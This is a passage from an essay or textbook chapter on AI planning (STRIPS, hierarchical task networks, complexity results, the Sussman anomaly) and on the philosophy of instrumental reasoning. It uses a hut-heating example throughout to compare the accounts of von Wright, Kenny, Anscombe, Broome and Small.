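If the search begins with the heater instead, it must meet two conditions, a delivered heater and fitted insulation. The insulation must be delivered before it can be fitted, and ordering it requires £500. Ordering the heater costs £60, so she needs £560 beforehand to have £500 left. She has £700, so this branch also succeeds. She cannot tell from the search which of the two plans to prefer.

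The table already contains most of what she had to find out. A 2 kW heater warms the hut only if the walls are insulated, and the search accounts for this only because someone listed "insulation fitted" among the heater's preconditions. Without that entry, the search would return a shorter and cheaper plan that leaves the hut at 8 °C.

STRIPS itself combines backward and forward search. Nilsson and Fikes point out that a relevant operator might come first, last or somewhere in the middle of the finished plan. The program therefore works back to an operator whose preconditions hold, applies it to its model of the world, and checks the goal against the new state. In their worked example, a robot starts at *a*, with object B at *b* and object C at *c*, and must get B to *k* and C away from *c*. The resulting plan is to go to *c*, push C to *b*, and push B to *k*.

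The program has the robot push C to *b*, where B is already standing, because this also puts the robot in position to push B. When the program adds the step of pushing C, it leaves the destination open, since anywhere other than *c* will do. It then determines that the robot must be at *b* to push B, so it sets C's destination to *b*, and the robot doesn't need a separate trip.

### Hierarchical task networks

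A planner that uses a hierarchical task network starts with a task to carry out instead of a condition to make true. It has a library of methods, each of which breaks a large task into smaller ones and gives their order. The planner chooses a task that is not yet a simple action, finds a method whose conditions hold, and replaces the task with the method's subtasks. It repeats this until only simple actions remain, in an order in which they will all work. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries another method.

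The starting task for the hut is "heat the hut". One method divides it into getting a stove, fitting it and lighting it. Another divides it into getting insulation and a heater, fitting the insulation and running the heater. "Getting a stove" is too large to do in one step, so a further method divides it into finding a supplier, telephoning and paying.

Planning with a task network resembles how people use recipes and professional routines, but it restricts which plans the planner can find. If the owner could borrow a stove from a neighbour, and borrowing were in her list of simple actions, backward search would find that action because it results in a stove at the hut, whereas a task network would find it only if one of the methods for getting a stove mentioned borrowing. The methods save a great deal of search by leaving out every plan that their author did not think of.

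### What search costs, and what a subgoal saves

A plan with six steps and ten options at each step has 10⁶, or 1,000,000, possible sequences. If the planner knows a state that the plan has to pass through halfway, she can search separately for three steps that lead to it and three that lead on from it. Each search covers 10³, or 1,000, sequences, so she has 2,000 to consider instead of a million. If she knew the right subgoal after every step, she would choose among ten options six times, for a total of 60.

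*Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves more generally that, under certain assumptions, solving a problem in levels, from abstract to detailed, reduces the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. A companion paper, *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning*, acknowledges that these assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general.

One reason is that the halfway state is given in the arithmetic, but the owner has to find it. Each candidate she tries takes 2,000 sequences, so after 500 candidates she has lost the whole saving. If a subgoal looks promising but doesn't lead to the end, the time spent reaching it is wasted.

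Searching backward makes the problem smaller only if fewer operators lead into the end than lead away from the start. That is true of the hut, because the owner could spend £700 on thousands of things and very few of them heat a building. In chess, by contrast, a player starts from one position but could win in an enormous number of final positions, so it makes more sense to search forward.

Subgoals also reduce search less when reaching one means undoing another. Korf (1985) illustrates this with the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. The natural subgoals are to put the pieces in place one at a time, but he observes that all known algorithms for the puzzle have to undo subgoals they have already achieved.

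Korf's remedy is the macro-operator, a fixed sequence of moves that the solver uses as if it were a single move. The sequence may disturb finished pieces along the way, as long as it puts them back by the end. With the right macros, the solver can place the cube's pieces in order after all. Korf's example therefore shows that whether subgoals help depends on the available operators, and that a solver may need to learn new ones first.

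### What the complexity results imply

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) covers STRIPS problems with a fixed, finite list of conditions, each either true or false. Bylander proves that deciding whether such a problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve them all in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

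Part of Bylander's proof uses halfway subgoals. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the algorithm tries every possible state as a halfway point. For each one, it checks whether N/2 steps can lead there from the start and another N/2 can lead from there to the end. It checks each half by splitting it in the same way. A plan of a million steps needs only about 20 rounds of halving, so the computer never has to store many states at once. But the algorithm has no method for choosing good halfway points. With 30 conditions there are about a billion possible states, and it may have to try them all at every level.

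The result holds even if every operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report that two preconditions and one effect are enough, which refuted a conjecture of Bylander's. The case of one precondition and one effect is still open. For that case, they used a solver to look for problems whose shortest solutions are as long as possible. With six conditions, and therefore 64 states, the longest such solution has 39 actions. Checking that none is longer took about two weeks on one processor core.

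Bylander argues from this that a theory of intelligence can't be right if it requires intractable computations, because no intelligent creature has time for them. This rules out a theory on which people can solve every planning problem the notation can express, but not the theory that people use means-ends analysis and often fail. Bylander accepts methods that efficiently solve most cases but not all. The result also doesn't make the hut difficult to plan, because it concerns the hardest problems anyone could write down, and the owner's takes a few lines.

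Many problems that researchers use as tests are also easier than the worst case. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, show that many standard test domains are solvable in low polynomial time if the goal is a single condition. The difficulty tends to come from goals that combine several conditions, whose subgoals can interfere with each other.

Bylander identifies three kinds of problem that an algorithm can always solve in polynomial time. Only one of them, in which operators have no preconditions, seems to him easy to solve by means-ends analysis. Another appears to need a good deal of forward search, which is a problem for the view that working back from the end is always best. Even in the case that seems to suit means-ends analysis, the method doesn't use its most distinctive step, setting subgoals, because there are no preconditions to satisfy.

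Some forms of planning are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether a plan exists. Bylander cites David Chapman's proof of this for a richer planning language, and later work showing that the result depends on having infinitely many objects. Erol, Hendler and Nau proved in *HTN Planning* (1994) that planning with hierarchical task networks is undecidable in general, even with finitely many objects, because a task's method can include the same task again and the steps of different tasks can interleave without limit.

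Undecidability means that a planner may run forever on a problem with no solution, and no program can always detect that there is none. A systematic search will still eventually find a plan if one exists. Erol and his colleagues also show that the problem becomes decidable if no task can contain itself, or if the methods put all their subtasks in a fixed order. The owner's recipes for heating a hut meet both conditions.

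Planning researchers also run language models on the tests they use for search programs. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave three models problems from a planning competition, written in a descendant of the STRIPS notation. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established search planner. All three models did worse when the researchers replaced meaningful names with arbitrary ones, though the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found for older models. The drop suggests that the models relied partly on familiar words, unlike LAMA, whose search does not depend on what the names mean.

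### How dividing up a problem goes wrong

The standard example of interfering subgoals is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who worked on planning programs at MIT in the 1970s. Block C is on block A, and block B is on the table next to them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

The goal seems to divide naturally into two subgoals, A on B and B on C. If the solver starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts with B on C, it can do that in one move, but C is still on top of A, so it has to take B off C to reach A. The best plan takes three moves. The solver moves C to the table as a step towards A on B, then puts B on C to achieve the second subgoal, and finally puts A on B to finish the first.

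So a planner that must finish one subgoal before starting the next fails on a three-move puzzle, even though the puzzle's two conditions are compatible. The stove and the £300 loan to the owner's brother are not, because she can't afford both, whatever order she takes the steps in. She needs more money or a different end, while the block-stacker only needs to plan its subgoals together.

A plan may also have to take the agent further from the end for a while. VanLehn describes a nine-year-old girl solving a puzzle about three men who want to cross a river. They weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, and their boat can carry only 200 pounds. She sent the two lighter men across and then wanted to send the heaviest. After a pause she said that she couldn't, "because someone has to sail the boat back". She then sent the lightest man back with the boat and solved the rest of the puzzle without a mistake.

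Over her five crossings, the number of men on the far bank goes from zero to two, one, two, one and finally three. A method that accepted only moves that increase this number would have stopped after the first crossing. VanLehn models her with means-ends analysis, which makes bringing the boat back a subgoal because the heaviest man can't cross unless the boat is on his side, even though a man has to return with it. Means-ends analysis can handle a detour like this when the preconditions of a useful operator require it. For the same reason, the hut owner can accept a colder hut for a few days if she has to strip out the old wall panels before she can fit insulation.

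A missing operator is harder to deal with, because nothing in the search points to it. In a classic puzzle that VanLehn describes, people must fix a candle to a wall using materials that include a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. People miss this as long as they see the box only as something that holds tacks. Even a thorough search of the actions they think they can take won't find the solution, because tacking up the box isn't among them.

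A solver can also include an operator that doesn't exist. A 60-year-old man who heard the same river puzzle as Cathy immediately answered that it would take two trips, since there were 400 pounds of men to move. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back, he supposed there must be a system of ropes.

Sometimes a failed search does reveal the gap. In a study by John Hayes and Herbert Simon, a man worked on a puzzle about a tea ceremony in which guests may ask, "may I perform this onerous task for you?" He took this as an offer to do a task that would still belong to the other person. But the goal required tasks to be transferred from one person to another, and no operator could do that on his reading. He went back to the instructions and found the other meaning. GPS could not have done this, because a programmer had to supply its operators and problem description, and it had no way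 to revise either.

### Which subgoals and options people think of

If good subgoals save so much search, we might expect people to choose them with that in mind. Carlos Correa and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, using 806 participants and route-finding problems on 30 small, randomly sampled networks of locations. Participants reported which locations they would use as subgoals, and the researchers compared these choices with a model that picks subgoals to reduce the computation needed for planning without making the routes much worse.

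The participants' choices fitted this model better than the two rival theories of what makes a good subgoal. But they fitted a simple rule best, which was to choose the location that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other locations. According to the model, this rule works well because such locations tend to save search. So people probably look for a bottleneck rather than calculate how much search a subgoal would save. In the hut, getting a stove delivered is a bottleneck, since every plan that uses a new stove includes that step.

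The networks had only a handful of places, and the participants knew all of them. But the hut owner has no list of everything she could do with £700, so some options have to occur to her before she can compare them. In nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States, Adam Morris, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues studied how options come to mind (*Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation*, 2021). They found that the options which came to mind were those that had been valuable in the past, even when past value was irrelevant to the current decision. People then compared these few options more carefully, using criteria that suited the decision.

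This is an efficient way to search, since what worked before often works again and weighing every possibility would take far too long. It also explains why some operators are missing. If the owner grew up with coal fires, she may think of three kinds of stove and compare them sensibly without ever thinking of insulation. Comparing them more carefully won't help her, because insulation isn't among her options. Consulting other people would help. Aristotle says we call in others to deliberate with us on important questions because we don't trust ourselves to decide alone. A neighbour who has just insulated his own hut could suggest that she do the same.

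## When a means follows from an end

The backward search gave the hut owner two plans, and she could write out either of them as reasoning that starts from her end. To judge that reasoning, we need to know how the means bears on the end. Perhaps the end will come about only if she takes the means, or perhaps it will come about if she does. With p for the end, and q and r for possible means, the two forms look like this:

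| | To a necessary means | To a sufficient means |
|---|---|---|
| End | The hut is to hold 16 °C (p) | The hut is to hold 16 °C (p) |
| Premise | It will hold 16 °C only if it has a source of heat (p only if q) | If a 5 kW stove burns in it, it will hold 16 °C (if r, then p) |
| Conclusion | Give it a source of heat (q) | Get a 5 kW stove burning in it (r) |

If we read each line as a statement of fact, ordinary deduction seems to support only the left-hand column. The hut is at 16 °C, and it can be at 16 °C only if it has a source of heat, so it has one. This is modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". The right-hand column, read the same way, is a textbook fallacy. A stove would explain why the hut is at 16 °C, but so would insulation and a small heater, so it doesn't follow that there is a stove.

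Yet most of what people do resembles the right-hand column. Small points out that a hungry person who eats a sandwich could have eaten something else. If only necessary means followed from ends, much sensible action would be either irrational or not based on reasoning at all. Small quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that there is something wrong with a person who relies on the premises of a valid argument, including a practical one, and refuses its conclusion. This standard creates the difficulty, because there is nothing wrong with an owner who accepts everything in the right-hand column and buys insulation and a heater instead.

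One response is to build the reason for her choice into the end. If she wanted the hut at 16 °C as cheaply as possible, only the £450 stove would do, so it would be a necessary means. Small accepts that there may be such cases. But she might have chosen the stove for no particular reason, or noticed the price only after finding both plans. In either case, her end was just a warm hut.

### Defining the two kinds of means

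In *A semantics for means-end relations*, Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2007) define these relations exactly, using von Wright's hut as their working example. They borrow a logic that computer scientists use to reason about programs, in which [a]p means that p holds after every possible outcome of action a, and ⟨a⟩p means that p holds after at least one.

- An action a is a weakly sufficient means to p if ⟨a⟩p. Doing it may bring about p.
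- It is a strongly sufficient means if [a]p and the agent can do a. Doing it will bring about p.
- It is a necessary means if p is attainable and every weakly sufficient means to p involves doing a along the way.

The conditions about what is possible prevent absurd results. An action that nobody can do has no outcomes, so p trivially holds after all of them. Without the second half of the definition, flying to the sun would be a sufficient means to a warm hut. No course of action leads to an unattainable end, so without the attainability condition every action would be a necessary means to it. Painting the door, for example, would be a necessary means to keeping the hut at 21 °C, which the owner can't afford to do.

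Hughes and his co-authors illustrate necessary means with a race that starts when an official fires a pistol. The official must load the pistol and then fire it, but doing both in that order isn't enough to start the race, because the official could unload the pistol in between. Firing a loaded pistol is only weakly sufficient, because it might misfire.

In the hut, the stove is sufficient but not necessary. Some source of heat is necessary but not sufficient, because the 2 kW heater would leave the bare hut at about 8 °C. Insulation is neither, since the stove works without it and insulation alone produces no heat. But it is a necessary part of one sufficient means, which is to insulate the hut and run the heater. Many ordinary steps are like this, and several of the accounts below have difficulty with them.

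### Von Wright on necessary means

Von Wright set out the left-hand form in 1963. Someone wants to make a hut habitable. It will not become habitable unless she heats it. Therefore she must heat it. He called this "must" a practical necessity, meaning something an agent has to do to attain his own end. Zwart, Franssen and Kroes (2018), in *Practical Inference*, explain that the inference is puzzling because one premise is about what somebody wants and the other is about what makes huts habitable, yet the conclusion is about what she must do.

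Von Wright answered that practical inferences are valid "in their own right" and don't reduce to older kinds of argument. On his view, a person who wants the end and understands that the act is necessary will, as a matter of logic, act. If she doesn't heat the hut, we have to say that she did not really want it to be habitable, or did not really think heating it was necessary.

On von Wright's view, it is impossible to fail to act on a practical inference. Suppose the owner wants a warm hut, knows that she needs some source of heat, and does nothing to get one. We would naturally say that she saw what followed and didn't do it, but von Wright has to deny that she had the want or the belief. Anscombe criticised the idea of logical compulsion in "Practical Inference", her 1974 reply to him. According to Small, she thought it confused logic with psychology. Logic doesn't force people to believe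 what follows from their beliefs either, and we don't conclude that someone who misses a consequence never believed the premises.

Zwart and colleagues object that von Wright may have solved the problem only by declaring a new kind of validity, and they try to derive the inference from more familiar logic. They read "she wants the hut to be habitable" as "she places herself under an obligation to make it habitable". The simplest version of their argument then relies on a widely accepted principle of deontic logic, the logic of obligation:

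□(A → B) → (OA → OB)

If A necessitates B and A ought to be the case, then B ought to be the case too. A habitable hut has to be heated, so if the hut ought to be habitable, it ought to be heated. They consider this version too crude because it leaves out actions and changes in the world. In their fuller version, every path from the present state to a habitable hut includes heating it.

The simple principle also has trouble with side effects. Suppose mice move into every warm hut in the district, so that a warm hut necessarily brings mice. The principle then implies that if the hut ought to be warm, there ought to be mice. But the owner isn't trying to attract mice, and her plan would work just as well if a neighbour's cat kept them out.

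### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

The philosopher Anthony Kenny started from sufficient means instead. In a 1966 article, which Small discusses at length, he proposed that the rules of practical inference should ensure that we never pass from a plan that would satisfy our desires to one that would not, just as the rules of ordinary inference ensure that we never pass from something true to something false. He called the property that the practical rules preserve "satisfactoriness."

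His rule is that the logic of satisfactoriness allows a step from B to A whenever ordinary logic allows a step from A to B. "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so a person whose aim is to hug someone may conclude that he is to hug Fred. An agent may also use factual premises, concluding r from the end p and a fact s whenever r and s together entail p.

So to test a proposed means to a warm hut, the owner asks whether it would guarantee 16 °C, given the facts about the hut:

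| Proposed means | Would it guarantee 16 °C? | Does Kenny's rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 kW stove | Yes | Yes |
| Insulation and the 2 kW heater | Yes | Yes |
| The 2 kW heater alone | No, about 8 °C | No |
| Insulation alone | No, there is no heat | No |
| Some source of heat | No, it might be too small | No |

The first four results seem right. The rule allows the stove even though the owner could do without it, and it rejects insulation without a heater. But the last result is strange, because "the hut needs some source of heat" looks like the most secure conclusion she could draw.

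### Anscombe's three objections

Anscombe's first objection is that Kenny's logic excludes merely necessary means, which she found comical. Kenny thought it was right to exclude them, because taking only a merely necessary means will not achieve the end. But the problem also affects plans that do work. Suppose the owner has concluded that she is to fit insulation and run a heater. She can't do both in one movement, so she needs to reach "fit the insulation" as a separate conclusion. Neither action alone entails doing both, so Kenny's rule doesn't let her infer either one from the pair.

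Small suggests a repair on which the owner may conclude that she is to fit the insulation only if she also concludes that she is to run the heater. More generally, a necessary means follows from an end only as part of a set of means that would together be sufficient. He also allows her to order insulation today without having chosen a heater, provided she reasonably expects to find one and to buy it when she needs it.

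This repair explains what goes wrong when someone carries out one necessary part of a plan but can't complete the rest. Brown (2024), in *The Use of Reason*, imagines a collection of baseball cards in a burning house. Nobody can save the cards without going in, but if nothing a person could do inside would save them, it isn't reasonable to go in. Similarly, if the hut's owner spends £500 on insulation and then can't find a suitable heater to buy, the insulation alone doesn't help her. She also can't carry out the plan that would have worked, because the £200 she has left won't buy the £450 stove.

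Anscombe's second objection is that Kenny's logic admits arbitrary additions. "I light the stove and whistle" entails "I light the stove", so from the end of lighting the stove the owner may conclude that she is to light it and whistle. Kenny knew this, and replied that the rule only permits the step. If whistling conflicted with something else she wanted, then not whistling would be among her ends and the step would fail. But as Small argues, it isn't enough that whistling does no harm. It doesn't help to light the stove, so she can't be whistling in order to light it. A plan is satisfactory if it would leave her ends satisfied, but practical reasoning also requires that its steps help to achieve them.

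The third objection is that a second logic is superfluous. Anscombe's example has two premises:

1. If plants are fed with certain substances, they will grow spectacularly.
2. If those substances are in the soil, the plants will be fed with them.

An observer who finds the substances in the soil can use these premises to predict spectacular growth. A gardener who wants spectacular growth can use the same premises in the opposite direction and put the substances in the soil. Both people rely on the same conditionals and logical relations, and the gardener's reasoning is practical because of what she uses them for. Small compares this to the road between Thebes and Athens, which is the same road in either direction. Kenny came to agree, and wrote in 1989 that practical and theoretical reasoning use the same logic.

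In *Intention*, Anscombe said that practical reasoning differs in form from reasoning towards a truth. In the later essay, she thought it hardly mattered whether we call them different kinds of inference, as long as we understand what they share and how they differ. She added that the conditionals have a practical use only when they concern the future and things our actions can affect.

Anscombe's account works well for the gardener and the stove, but it is less clear how it covers necessary means, which she had criticised Kenny for leaving out. The gardener reasons from the "then" part of each conditional back to the "if" part. The owner has to reason forward, as the observer does, to get from "if the hut is warm, it has a source of heat" to a source of heat. But if the owner may always reason forward from her end, she can also get from a warm hut to mice. Anscombe could reply that reasoning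 is practical when it is used to find means, and the mice are not a means. Small agrees that this excludes the mice, but thinks it does not explain why the step to a source of heat is valid. His own repair explains it, because a source of heat is part of every set of means that would warm the hut.

### Price's objection from contraposition

Price argues that neither kind of practical inference is a logical inference from one intention to another. In ordinary logic, if B follows from A, then "not A" follows from "not B", which is called contraposition. A man who intends to avoid a hangover might decide not to drink five double whiskies, which is a necessary means, or not to drink anything, which is a sufficient one. If these were logical inferences, he should also be willing to reason by contraposition from "I will drink five double whiskies" to "I will have a hangover", and from "I will drink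 something" to "I will have a hangover". Price says that the first gives a consequence rather than a means, and that the second makes no sense.

Small replies that contraposition requires less of a practical reasoner than Price assumes. A man who drinks five double whiskies, knowing they will give him a hangover, may have to give up the end of avoiding one, but he doesn't have to adopt a hangover as his end. To think otherwise is like confusing someone who has stopped believing a claim with someone who believes it is false. Drinking nothing is only one sufficient means of avoiding a hangover, so a man who rejects it can use another, such as having one small glass of wine.

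Small also tries to show that the contraposed inference has a practical use. He imagines a partygoer who wants alcohol, doesn't mind a hangover, and sees two unmarked bowls of punch. Someone warns him that the orange punch will give him a hangover, so he chooses it. This example is less convincing, because the partygoer treats the predicted hangover as a sign that the punch contains alcohol, not as a means of getting it. He would be just as satisfied if he drank the punch and woke up feeling fine.

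The relation of means to end doesn't contrapose. Lighting the stove is a means to warming the hut, but keeping the hut cold isn't a means to keeping the stove unlit. Price concludes that practical inference isn't logical inference. One could equally conclude, with Small, that contraposition works differently in practical reasoning. Either way, the "if" of ordinary logic doesn't fully capture the thought that one thing is a means to another.

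### Broome's rule for instrumental reasoning

Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, builds the missing elements into the agent's beliefs. On his rule, an agent may form the intention to bring about m if three conditions hold:

- She intends e.
- She believes that m is "a means implied by" e. That is, if m were not so, then because of that e would not be so.
- She believes that m is "up to" her. That is, if she did not intend m, then because of that m would not be so.

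Broome uses an example to show that a bare conditional is too weak. Someone intends to go to a conference and believes that she won't go unless she registers in advance. She is hopeless at administration, so she has delegated her registration to a secretary. She still believes the conditional, but it would be a mistake for her to conclude "I shall register in advance" and form that intention. Registering isn't up to her, because it will happen whether or not she intends it.

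In another version, she can get to the conference only in a colleague's car, and the colleague is efficient and will make sure she registers. She won't get there without being registered, but her registration is only a side effect of taking the lift. Here the belief that fails is that registering is a means implied by going. The same condition explains why the mice aren't part of the hut owner's plan. Any warm hut will have mice, but a lack of mice wouldn't make it cold.

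Broome also explains why the bare conditional is tempting. "I shall attend the conference" can express either an intention or a belief. If each sentence in the argument expresses a belief, the argument is modus ponens, and we mistake its validity for that of the practical reasoning that uses the same words.

Broome's rule is a permission because he found that a requirement would not work, partly because of contraposition. Rationality requires the hut's owner to intend to buy a heat source if she intends the hut to be warm, believes that this requires buying one, and thinks that buying one is up to her. It follows that if she intends a warm hut and thinks that buying a heat source is up to her, but doesn't intend to buy one, rationality requires her not to believe that she needs one. But it would be absurd for her to conclude that the hut doesn't need heating because she doesn't intend to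 buy a heat source. Broome therefore defines correct reasoning by which attitudes an agent may base on which others.

The requirement also applies too late to guide reasoning. It applies only when the agent believes that the means depends on her intending it now, and reasoning takes time. The insulation and heater take nine days, so they won't be ready by 1 December if the owner orders them after 22 November. If the conclusion that she is to order them were correct only at the last possible moment, she would always reach it too late. A permission lets her decide earlier.

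The words "up to me" also bear on a dispute between von Wright and Anscombe. Von Wright claimed that the person who draws a practical conclusion must be the person whose end it serves. Anscombe offered a counterexample in which a woman says she wants a message to reach someone by four o'clock, and that it won't unless her subordinate takes it. She hands it over without another word and he takes it, though he needn't share her end or believe what she said. Small replies that such a subordinate normally has an end of his own, such as keeping his job. If he had none, he would be like someone who believes a conclusion on the basis of premises he doesn't believe, which is hard to see as inference.

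### Broome and the breakfast menu

Broome's rule applies directly to means that are necessary for the end. Elsewhere he holds that when any of several means would do, the agent should intend to take one or another of them and then choose the one she believes is best. The hut owner would first intend to get either a stove or insulation with a heater, because the hut won't be warm unless she gets one or the other.

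Brown objects that people rarely know all the alternatives. Someone who wants breakfast may make eggs because eggs come to mind first. She doesn't believe that she must have eggs, yogurt or oatmeal, since there are plenty of other breakfasts, many of which she has never considered. Yet there is nothing wrong with her reasoning. Likewise, the owner might be able to borrow a stove, so her list of two may be incomplete. She could add "or some other means", but then she would have concluded only that she is to do something that works, which is almost nothing. All the useful thinking lies in finding a particular means, and Brown thinks an account of instrumental reasoning should start there. (How she should choose once she has found several is a further question.)

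Small gives a counterexample to the other half of Broome's rule. Nobody can bake a Victoria sponge without baking a cake, and if a person didn't bake a cake, then because of that he wouldn't bake a Victoria sponge. On Broome's definition, baking a cake is therefore a means implied by baking the sponge. But nobody bakes a cake as a step towards a Victoria sponge, because "baking a cake" is a vaguer description of the same action. The counterexample matters little in practice, since intending to bake a cake won't lead the baker to make a mistake, but it shows that "because of that" doesn't fully explain what a means is.

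### Facts that defeat the inference

All the inferences so far can also fail because of something the agent has left out. In Anscombe's best-known example, from *Intention*, a man over 60 believes that vitamin X benefits every man above that age and that pigs' tripe contains plenty of it. He sees a dish of tripe in front of him, so he takes some. She says nobody could think these premises entail that he will have some, yet he is clearly reasoning.

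Small lists facts that could undermine the man's conclusion. He might be a vegetarian, or already full. Tripe is fairly high in cholesterol, which matters if his end is to stay healthy, and this tripe might belong to someone else. A valid deduction stays valid when premises are added, but each of these facts could make it wrong for the man to eat the tripe, even though his original premises are still true. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible.

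Two kinds of defeat need different remedies. Suppose the owner discovers that a bird's nest is blocking the chimney. The stove then won't heat the hut, so her premise "if I fit a stove, the hut will be warm" was true only on the assumption that nothing was in the way. Hughes and colleagues allow for this with a special conditional that can hold given what the agent knows and cease to hold when she learns more.

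Now suppose the chimney is clear, but smoke from the stove would make her brother ill when he visits. The stove would still heat the hut, so no change to the conditional will help. The stove is now a bad choice because it damages something else she cares about. Kenny can deal with this by requiring a plan to satisfy all her ends together, so that fitting the stove is no longer satisfactory. But this works only for ends she has included. If she didn't think of her brother when she wrote out her reasoning, the inference will seem as good as before.

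Anscombe distinguishes both kinds of defeat from a fault in the end itself. In her view, practical reasoning can be valid even if its end is bad, just as a deduction can be valid even if its premises are false. The man who pumps poisoned water to kill a household may have reasoned correctly from his end to his means, but he was wrong to have that end.

### Which account covers which cases

The hut gives us four cases on which to compare the accounts:

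| Conclusion | Von Wright's form | Kenny | Broome | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide some source of heat | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed as part of a plan that would work |
| Fit the stove, though insulation and a heater would do | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed only by way of a list of alternatives | Allowed |
| Fit insulation when she can't get a heater | Allowed if she has no other course | Not allowed | Allowed if she has no other course and still intends a warm hut | Not allowed |
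| Bring in mice | The "only if" premise doesn't exclude it | Not allowed alone, but "fit the stove and bring in mice" passes | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Small's account gives the right answer in all four cases, but partly because he puts the idea of a means into the premise. On his view, the owner reasons from "fitting a stove is a means to warming the hut" rather than from "if I fit a stove, the hut will be warm", and the means must be one she can carry out herself. His account excludes mice and whistling because they aren't means to anything she wants. Brown sets out instrumental inference in much the same way.

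This describes good practical reasoning accurately but doesn't analyze what makes one thing a means to another. Small thinks that "means" belongs to the form of practical thought, somewhat as "if" belongs to the form of ordinary argument, so it may not need an analysis. Broome attempts one, and despite the problem of the sponge, his conditions are more useful for diagnosing a particular mistake. The conference-goer can use them to identify exactly which of her beliefs fails to support an intention to register.

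Broome's account also seems better able to explain why an owner who wants a warm hut makes a mistake if she refuses every source of heat, but not if she refuses only the stove. If reasoning to sufficient means only ever permits a conclusion, it is hard to see why refusing every source would be a mistake. Brown replies that every answer to the question of how to achieve the end includes any necessary means. An owner who refuses the stove can still insulate the hut and buy a heater. If she refuses every source of heat, she has no way to warm the hut, so she can't consistently go on intending to warm it.

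## Choosing among means and settling on one

The hut owner has found two ways to warm the hut, and her end doesn't determine which to take. Aristotle advises asking which would do it "most easily and best". The insulation and heater are arguably easier, since they take 9 days instead of 14 and don't depend on a chimney. The stove costs £110 less and has a kilowatt to spare. Aristotle gives her two criteria but no way to weigh one against the other.

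### Comparing the courses

One answer is to put everything on a single scale. Say that a hut fit to live in by 1 December is worth £2,000 to the owner. She multiplies that by each course's chance of success and subtracts the cost, which she pays whether or not the course works:

| Course | Chance of success | Chance × £2,000 | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 0.9 | £1,800 | £450 | £1,350 |
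| Insulation and heater | 0.8 | £1,600 | £560 | £1,040 |

The stove comes out £310 ahead. The calculation is an example of what Wallace and Kiesewetter call the maximising conception of practical rationality. On that conception, a person should take the action with the highest expected utility, given her preferences and her confidence in the possible outcomes. Money stands in for utility here.

The result depends heavily on the chances, and one of them may depend on her. Perhaps the insulation's chance is only 0.8 because fitting it is tedious and she knows she might give up halfway. Philosophers disagree about whether she should count this against choosing the insulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses an example from Jackson and Pargetter, in which Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book. He can't review it unless he accepts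 the commission, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to decline. Kiesewetter points out that they also think he ought to accept and write the review, and that this gives him two obligations he can't meet together.

For the owner, the answer seems to depend on what she can still control. She shouldn't treat 0.8 as fixed if she could simply resolve to finish the job, but if she has already abandoned three such jobs, she would be foolish to ignore them.

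If the insulation's chance rose to 0.955, the two courses would tie, because 0.955 × £2,000 − £560 = £1,350. But she might still prefer one. The stove carries a 10% chance of leaving her £450 poorer in a cold hut, while the insulation carries a 4.5% chance of leaving her £560 poorer in one. Wallace and Kiesewetter cite Buchak for the view that a rational person may care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about maximising expected utility. An owner who most wants to avoid a cold hut could therefore choose the insulation.

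She might also skip the comparison and take the first course that is good enough, which philosophers call satisficing. Suppose any course with an expected value of at least £1,000 will do. If she thinks of insulation first, she buys it and never finds out that the stove was worth £310 more. Stopping early can be sensible even by a maximiser's standards. If another day of telephoning suppliers has a one-in-ten chance of finding a £310 improvement, that day of searching is worth £31 to her, and she may have better uses for the time.

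Slote, whom Wallace and Kiesewetter also cite, makes the bolder claim that rational people are often content with what is good enough even when they know that something better is available. This is hard to accept about means. If the owner knows both quotes and picks the insulation, which is £310 worse, she presumably has some reason, such as disliking coal smoke. Once she counts that reason, the insulation may not be worse. Slote's claim is more plausible about ends, since she can decide that 16 °C is warm enough and not want any more.

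### Ties, and options that resist ranking

All of these methods use considerations that her end does not supply. An owner who picks the cheaper course need not have had a *cheaply* warmed hut as her end, so Anscombe's point about ends that people adopt only along the way applies here too. If she had no preference and just picked one, she would not have reasoned badly, because the end does not determine the choice.

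Raz's principle, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone with an undefeated reason to do something has reason to follow "any one (but only one)" of the plans that would help her do it. The restriction to one plan matters because, once a working stove is in place, insulation and a heater would only add to the cost.

When two means are equally good, more thought will not help in choosing between them. The encyclopedia's example is a shopper who ought to take a can of beans and can reach two equally good ones. It isn't true that he ought to take the left-hand can, or that he ought not to. He has to take one of them, and he could toss a coin to decide which.

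Some options are not equally good but still can't be ranked. The stove would give the owner a fire to sit beside, and the insulation would give her a hut that needs no coal. She might find that neither is better overall. To check whether this is a tie, she can imagine that the stove costs £10 less. If the two were exactly equal, the lower price would make the stove better, so if she is still undecided, they were not equal.

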